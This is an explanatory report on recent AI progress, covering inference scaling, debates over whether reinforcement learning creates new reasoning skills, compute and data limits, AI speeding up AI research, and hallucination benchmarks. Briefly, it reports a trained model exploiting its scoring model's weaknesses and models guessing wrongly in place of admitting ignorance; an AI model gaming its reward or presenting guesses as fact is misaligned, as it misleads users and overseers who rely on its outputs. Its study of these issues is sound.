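A reasoning model can use extra inference compute to think for longer or to make several separate attempts. If a model gets a problem right only 40% of the time but rarely makes the same mistake twice, its most common answer will usually be the right one. Taking the most common answer raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, but making 16 attempts uses 16 times as many tokens as making one. If a program can check the answers, as with code or a formal proof, only one attempt has to be right.

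The returns from more reasoning diminish quickly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings in September. The highest setting used 11 times as many tokens as the lowest and raised the model's score on the firm's index from 58 to 66. The second-highest scored 65 at $2.72 per task, so the last point cost $1.04 (38%) more per task.

Models with top scores can also be slow. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gives Artificial Analysis's figures for Claude Fable 5.2, which averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, or about $35 an hour. That is cheap for skilled work if the result is good, but the model is far too slow for a conversation. It took more than four minutes to produce its first token and used almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, so these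 costs are not comparable with those for Fable 5.1.

### New abilities or old ones?

A model that fails on its first attempt might succeed on its hundredth. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. Training that raised its success rate per attempt from 1% to 50% would greatly improve its score on a single attempt but add little to its score over 256 attempts.

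In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning training mostly does this. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
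| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as good on a single attempt, but the untrained one could solve more of the problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and visual problems as well as maths. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, an untrained model solved 23 after many attempts, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

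Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and less likely to find some others. The formula for A suggests why. A model learns only from its own attempts, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, doesn't have this limit. When they tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it did better than the untrained model at every number of attempts.

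Research on models' internal workings suggests the same. Hu and colleagues describe evidence that models already have an internal representation of backtracking before they are trained to reason, and conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Models that check their work and set subgoals before this training also gain more from it than models that don't.

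### Was the test fair?

One objection is that some of the untrained model's successes were luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right one by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained to reason, and counts an attempt as a success only if another model judges its reasoning correct. The untrained model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked for flawed reasoning by hand, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six hardest AIME problems they could judge. Luck also can't explain their programming results, since code rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

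The training may also have been too short. The 450 steps in the table amount to about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. NVIDIA reports that its researchers expanded the range of problems a model could solve by training it for much longer. When progress levelled off, they had the model make more attempts at each problem. At a 1% success rate, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success to learn from, compared with 92% of groups of 256. With more attempts per problem, the share of problems the model could learn from rose from 41% to 62%.

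The best-supported objection to Yue and colleagues is that they used the wrong problems. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply them in sequence. The model learned to combine operations in ways it had not seen, including chains of more than two. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. In an accompanying post, Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k fails to improve only on tasks where the model already does well before reinforcement learning.

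Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this idea by controlling all of the models' training data. They pretrained small models on arithmetic story problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

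On problems with up to 10 operations, the training raised accuracy on a single attempt but never raised pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the researchers trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42%. It improved even on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard worked less well. The models also needed some relevant knowledge from pretraining. Reinforcement learning could not extend their skills to a new kind of story that made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but 1% was enough.

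### What the studies of 2026 add

The clearest evidence for new ability comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They pretrained a small model on an artificial puzzle that involves shortening strings of letters by applying rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder puzzles by applying one rule at a time.

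Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test puzzles within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards it could reliably solve the hard ones within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". It learned this even though the pretraining data contained no merged rules and the score depended only on the format and the final letter. When trained to imitate its own successful attempts, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, partly because it copied their invalid steps along with the valid ones.

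This refutes the idea that the untrained model's abilities always limit what training can achieve. But the hard puzzles were hard only because of the token limit, so the untrained model might have solved them slowly with more tokens. The new skill was a set of shortcuts built from rules the model already knew. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, to simplify logic circuits.

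Other studies disagree about how much a model needs to know before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts if they had already seen examples of two-part problems. Models that had mastered the individual skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve at all, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning strengthened individual maths skills but left accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

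*Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These are averages over single attempts, so they do not show whether the models could occasionally solve the chains before this training.

Together, the studies suggest that reinforcement learning can build new skills out of existing ones, provided the model sometimes succeeds during practice. There is little evidence that it can create a skill from nothing. On problems well covered in pretraining, such as ordinary competition maths, it seems mainly to make models more reliable. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and companies have not published comparable tests of their frontier models.

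The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle the dispute, because nobody outside the companies knows what the same models could do before reasoning training. They do show that reliability can matter as much as new skills. Suppose a proof has 100 steps that must all be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, and has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. One could say the weaker model already had the ability to write the proof, but in practice nobody would have seen it do so.

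Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the ceiling, the trained models they studied were far below it. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. On the competition problems, every trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the untrained model's score with 256 attempts. Better algorithms could therefore improve models a great deal without giving them any new skills.

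### Is progress coming from longer answers?

Reinforcement learning gets little information from each token. An attempt of 10,000 tokens may be graded only once, as right or wrong, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly. He writes that most of its benefit comes from enabling models to think for longer, and that it only modestly improves answers of a fixed length. He roughly estimates that increasing reinforcement learning tenfold helps about as much as tripling inference compute. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning would help only as much as an 80-fold increase in inference compute.

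In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord also argues that most of the recent progress comes from letting models think for longer. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. If Ord is right, each improvement makes the models more expensive to use, and progress should slow as their cost approaches that of human workers.

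Greenblatt (2026), *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, disagrees, pointing out that costs also rise because models take on larger tasks. If a model spends $1 on an hour's work and its successor spends $10 on ten hours' work, the cost per hour of work is the same. On Redwood Research's blog, he writes that he suspects most progress in 2025 was of this kind. He makes a partial exception for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably required much more computation relative to the cost of a person. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a task that is expensive today may soon be cheap.

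Some evidence supports Ord. On the same index, Claude Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, and larger tasks cannot explain the increase. Its cost per task rose by only 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, but would have risen by about 64% if Anthropic had not cut one of its prices. But NVIDIA's broader training shortened answers to maths problems by 745 tokens and raised accuracy, so reinforcement learning can do more than lengthen reasoning.

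Greenblatt's distinction is sound, but public data make it hard to tell how much each effect contributed. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, just as progress sped up in 2024. A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a later version of Greenblatt's post, suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If so, progress is getting more expensive relative to human work.

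### Work that a program cannot check

DeepSeek tested R1 at several stages of its development, and the results show how far reasoning training carried over to other tasks. The first reinforcement learning stage focused on reasoning, while the final stage also rewarded responses that people would probably prefer. The last two benchmarks in this table use another model to judge responses to general requests.

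| | Before reasoning stage | After reasoning stage | Before final stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning training added 15 points on the AIME but less than 6 on AlpacaEval, and the Arena-Hard score fell. Scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two general tests, rose sharply only in the final training stage. Those gains may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to create the preference data.

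A program can't reliably score an essay. Another model can do the scoring, but Guo and colleagues found that with enough training, the model being trained learns to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses. They therefore used preference scores in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes using expert demonstrations to train models to reason, which would remove the need for a checker.

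Newer models have improved at work that needs judgement, though extra thinking seems to help less there. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives results from AA-Briefcase, a test of professional knowledge work. Opus 5 met 56% of the quality criteria at its "high" setting, for $10.41 per task. At its maximum setting it met 58%, but each task took $17.79 and more than 36 minutes. The quality of its analysis was rated almost 300 Elo points above Fable 5's, which means it would win about five comparisons in six. It is unclear from these results whether that lead came from reasoning training, better pretraining or something else.

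## What drives the improvement, and how long can it continue?

Developers can improve a language model by using more training compute, finding methods that get more out of each operation, or training on better data. Researchers develop these methods and data with growing help from AI, and their experiments also need a lot of compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He is Anthropic's chief science officer and has figures that outsiders lack. If he is right, the supply of chips and electricity limits progress less directly than people often assume, and more depends on whether researchers can keep up their pace.

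### What more compute buys

The effect of training compute on a model's loss is unusually predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the loss closely followed

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict every word of a text. A and B are constants, and the best fit had α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Pretraining takes about 6 × N × D operations. If developers divide these in the best way between a larger model and more text, the formula becomes

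L = E + k/C^0.154,

where C is the training compute, k is another constant and the exponent is αβ/(α + β). Such a small exponent makes progress expensive.

| Training compute | Loss above E |
|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 2× | 90% |
| 10× | 70% |
| 90× | 50% |
| 8,100× | 25% |

Every halving multiplies the compute by 90. Steady progress by this route therefore requires exponential growth in compute.

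A lower pretraining loss usually means a more capable model, but it doesn't measure what the model learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, although o3 scored 22 points higher on a capability index.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. When loss is calculated with natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means that the model typically gives the correct token a 17% higher probability, compared with 2% for a fall of 0.022.

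The gains of 2024 and 2025 came largely from training after pretraining, while in 2026 progress in pretraining itself sped up. OpenAI's chart has no figures for compute, so it cannot show whether larger training runs or better methods caused the speedup. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research.

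### Better algorithms

Researchers combine the two inputs in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose developers use four times as much training compute each year, close to the long-run growth in Epoch AI's data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, including the effect of better data. Effective compute would then grow 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year, or 4.6 doublings, with 2 from training compute and 2.6 from efficiency. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the same 24-fold gain would take 21 months instead of 12.

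In this example, efficiency accounts for 56% of the growth. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share of overall progress higher, at perhaps 60% to 80%.

Kaplan's evidence is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says many of the models used far less than 10^26 (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). At a sixfold gain in efficiency, a model that needed 10^26 operations a year ago would need 1.7 × 10^25 today. If Kaplan is right about the overestimates, outsiders have probably also underestimated the efficiency gains, since they infer efficiency from ability and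 compute.

There are two reasons not to conclude that compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan's statement covers most models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, also thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26 operations.

Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10% of the work in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A company that adopts the design and then scales up would credit the fourfold gain to the algorithm, although the gain also depended on the larger scale.

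Researchers also need compute to test their ideas for better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Chips, electricity and money

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* how large a single training run could be by 2030. Electricity would be the first limit, at about 2 × 10^29 operations, followed by chip production at about 9 × 10^29. The estimates are two years old, but Anthropic's figure makes these limits look more distant. A run of 10^26 operations is 2,000 times smaller than the electricity limit. If runs grew fourfold each year for four more years, they would reach 2.6 × 10^28 operations, still well below that limit.

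An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A cluster of 100,000 of them would need 29 days for a training run of 10^26 operations and would draw roughly 150 megawatts. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

Besides final training runs, companies also use their chips to run experiments, generate attempts for reinforcement learning and serve customers, and long-running agents need a great deal of computing power. Chips can therefore be scarce even when no single run comes near the limit. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that compute is currently tripling each year. If that growth slowed, companies would have to choose between answering more customer requests now and running more experiments for the next model.

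Power is harder to add quickly because new plants and grid connections often take years. In 2025, Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI projected that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, the output of 4 to 16 large nuclear reactors. They assumed that the largest runs would keep growing as they had, so companies that rely more on better algorithms would need less power.

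Revenue has been growing faster than compute, which has grown threefold a year, and this makes the spending easier to sustain. Todd calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold, mainly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, made up more of the total. Revenue cannot keep outpacing compute for long. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue that grew eightfold every year would, after three and a half years, take in more than the whole world economy produces. Investors can fund further growth for a time, but only if they expect profits, and most of the chief executives PwC surveyed had seen no financial benefit from AI.

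### Text, practice tasks and diminishing returns

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text and projects that developers will have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that stock. Under the scaling law, the optimal amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so the full stock is enough for about 400 times as much compute as Llama used. Training Llama took about 4 × 10^25 operations, so the text would run out at about 1.5 × 10^28. A company that starts at 10^26 operations and increases its compute fourfold a year would reach that limit in about three and a half years.

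Developers can stretch the limit by repeating good text a few times with little loss, adding images and video, and having models write new training material. But much of the 300 trillion tokens is poor quality, and companies often train small models on far more text than the formula recommends because small models are cheaper to run. A shortage of text will probably reduce the gains from pretraining gradually before it stops any developer.

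Reinforcement learning needs different material, which developers call environments. Each environment gives the model a task, a setting to act in and a way to score the result. Developers can keep making environments, so the supply isn't fixed. But once a model succeeds on every attempt at a task, it learns nothing more from it, and developers need a harder one. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Models can now write many of the tasks themselves, which lowers the cost for programming and mathematics. Model-written tasks help less in fields where experts disagree about what counts as good work, because the scores are unreliable.

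Diminishing returns could slow progress even if all these supplies kept growing. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by reallocating compute, but one that already uses half can at most double it. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The unreleased models show no sign of this slowdown yet. According to 机器之心, an internal Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2.

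New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For years companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. AI could now supply much more research labour than hiring ever did, and progress over the next few years depends heavily on how useful that labour is.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It based this on about 15 interviews and on internal data about benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, Bot Mutiny reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It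 saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed evidence that readers would need to check either judgement properly. According to METR, the company did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic's formal threshold for this kind of acceleration is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in a November stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

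Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments too. If labour and research compute both rose fourfold, progress would be four times as fast, and compute would account for 45% of the gain, measured in doublings. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the actual acceleration.

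The point about research compute is sound, and METR's finding about training compute does not refute it. But an incentive to buy more chips is weaker evidence than a record of using them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which would help resolve the disagreement.

### Research judgement

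Besides programming, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill that researchers call taste. *TastyBench* treats taste as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. A model with good taste could ease the bottleneck that Tadepalli describes.

For example, if better choices made all of a company's experiments twice as informative, its software progress would be 2^0.45, or about 1.4, times as fast under Greenblatt's formula.

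A leading model did only modestly well on one test of this skill. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model must pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would score 50% on average. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest effort setting. That is about nine more pairs than guessing would get right on average, so it is weak evidence of good judgement. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may do better. The test also covers only the choice between written proposals, not the planning of further experiments as results come in.

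### What does eight times as much code mean?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The most cautious way to interpret the figure assumes that faster coding leaves everything else unchanged. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

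1/((1 − f) + f/s).

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.0625)). Even instant coding would only double the overall speed, because the other half would take as long as before.

Kwa noticed that this formula does not fit Anthropic's data. The formula assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If so, engineers whose research went 1.8 times as fast would produce only 1.8 times as much code, and they could never produce more than twice as much. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the extra code is of little use.

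Economists often use a more flexible assumption, called Cobb-Douglas, in which more of one input can partly make up for a lack of the other:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

Eight times as much code and the same amount of other work then produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa also tried a more general version with a parameter σ, which describes how easily code can replace other work. When σ is 0, code and other work must be combined in fixed proportions, and when σ is 1, the formula is Cobb-Douglas.

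| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researchers' overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.8× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.1× |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold output.

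Kwa's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. In an early-2025 METR experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.8 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps more with unimportant code than important code, the researchers' speed-up drops to a factor of between 1.8 and 2.1. People may also produce code because it has become easy or fun. One reply to Kwa describes testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

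Kwa puts the effect of coding agents at about 2.5, not counting AI's help with other work, and notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him. In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at 4, and by autumn their informal estimates had reached about 12. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold speed-up strictly, as being as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that AI was providing a speed-up that large. There is good reason to distrust such surveys, because programmers in METR's early-2025 experiment thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

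Making researchers faster speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. If research compute stays the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make software progress 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Since software supplies only 2.6 of the 4.6 yearly doublings in effective compute, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. That is below METR's central estimate of 2 for Anthropic but within the range of 1.1 to 2.9 from other analyses.

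Cotra works in the opposite direction, using METR's result to infer how much researchers' labour has sped up. Twice the overall pace would mean 9.2 doublings a year. If hardware still supplied 2 of them, efficiency would have to supply 7.2 instead of 2.6, nearly three times as many. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in efficiency. Her range of 2 to 3 for efficiency therefore gives about 4 to 9 for labour. She raises this to about 10 because several months of faster progress have already used up many of the easier ideas.

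The two methods need not conflict, because Kwa's figure covers only coding in the second quarter, while Cotra's covers all work in the autumn. But if Anthropic did give its researchers many more chips, as Tadepalli suspects, the labour speed-up needed to explain METR's result is much less than tenfold.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. This loop can keep accelerating without a growing supply of chips only if three conditions hold. AI must be able to do nearly all of the research, since the remaining human tasks would otherwise slow the whole process. More research labour must be useful even when experiments are limited. And the AI workforce must grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

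Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, expresses the last condition as a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the amount of research those chips can do. If r is above 1, the extra research more than offsets the growing difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each takes longer. Here is how long successive doublings would take if the first took six months.

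| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is physically impossible, so some limit would have to stop the acceleration, but a lot could happen before then. With r = 0.5, the acceleration fades.

The threshold of 1 is too low unless the compute needed for experiments also falls. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone raises research inputs by a factor of 2^0.55, so r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. More efficient algorithms do reduce the compute that many experiments need, so the threshold is probably between 1 and 1.8.

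A rough calculation shows how uncertain the answer is. If research compute triples each year and research labour doubles, research inputs grow 2.4-fold under Greenblatt's formula. With efficiency growing sixfold, r is 2.0, enough for acceleration even at the higher threshold. But the sixfold figure may come partly from algorithms that work well only at scale, and a company with a fixed number of chips could not keep scaling up. In another invented example, Davidson supposes that new algorithms deliver a 3.3-fold gain when the company also triples its training compute, but only 2.5-fold at the old scale. A correction of that size would lower r from 2.0 to about 1.6, between the two thresholds. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their efficiency gains every few months, before they have scaled up much.

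Cotra argues that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. This requires every part of the loop to hold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious, but the study made him think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, because it showed that a given improvement in AI adds much more research labour than he had expected. The study is also evidence against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute. It does not test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace, and he remains unsure whether acceleration will sustain itself.

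METR's measurements give some support to the argument that the acceleration will fade. The doubling at Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, but research also depends on judgements that nobody can score quickly. Large training runs also take weeks, regardless of the researchers' ability. Companies could provide better evidence by training models with their newest algorithms and last year's amount of compute, as Davidson proposes. This would show how much of the gain remains without more compute.

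## Where are the models still unreliable?

When GPT-6.2 Astra fails to answer a factual question correctly, it is more likely to give a wrong answer than to respond "I don't know". Agents that can do a day's work may also fail at a task they completed on the previous attempt. Some of these weaknesses have shrunk a great deal in the past year, while others have hardly changed.

### False statements

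A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The benchmark AA-Omniscience measures how prone models are to hallucination by asking them difficult questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the measure as

hallucination rate = wrong answers/(wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

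The rate is the share of guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

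Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each either answers the other 400 wrongly or declines to answer. The first model, with a rate of 59%, gets 236 of those 400 wrong, so 28% of all the answers it gives are false. The second, with a rate of 4%, gets 16 wrong, so less than 3% of its answers are false.

In practice, the models also differ in how much they know. The firm's published scores imply roughly these results for every 1,000 questions:

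| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. Argon makes very few false statements but fully answers only about half the questions. A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest, at 8%.

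The best models have improved quickly on this test. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a version of the test that is slightly harder for most models. But newer models do not always guess less. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, while its successor's was 59%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, had found that general ability was a poor guide to factual reliability.

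OpenAI's own figures are much lower. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that it first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected the model customers could use. Neither figure is comparable with the 50% from AA-Omniscience, which uses hard questions and calculates the rate only over those the model failed to answer correctly.

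Models also invent less when they have the relevant data. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested models on analysing databases that included company filings and hospital records. Depending on the model, an average of 0.6% to 4.1% of findings contained information that could not have come from the data. The models were older ones, such as GPT-5.2, and the researchers counted only unsupported statements that happened to be true, not other kinds of error. Still, the figures suggest that giving a model the source documents is safer than relying on its memory.

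### Why models guess

Hallucinations come partly from pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai and colleagues point out that some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of such birthdays wrong if a fifth of them appear only once in the training text.

Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but most benchmarks give developers little reason to do so. A typical test awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025) also argues that such grading encourages both models and the companies training them to attempt every question.

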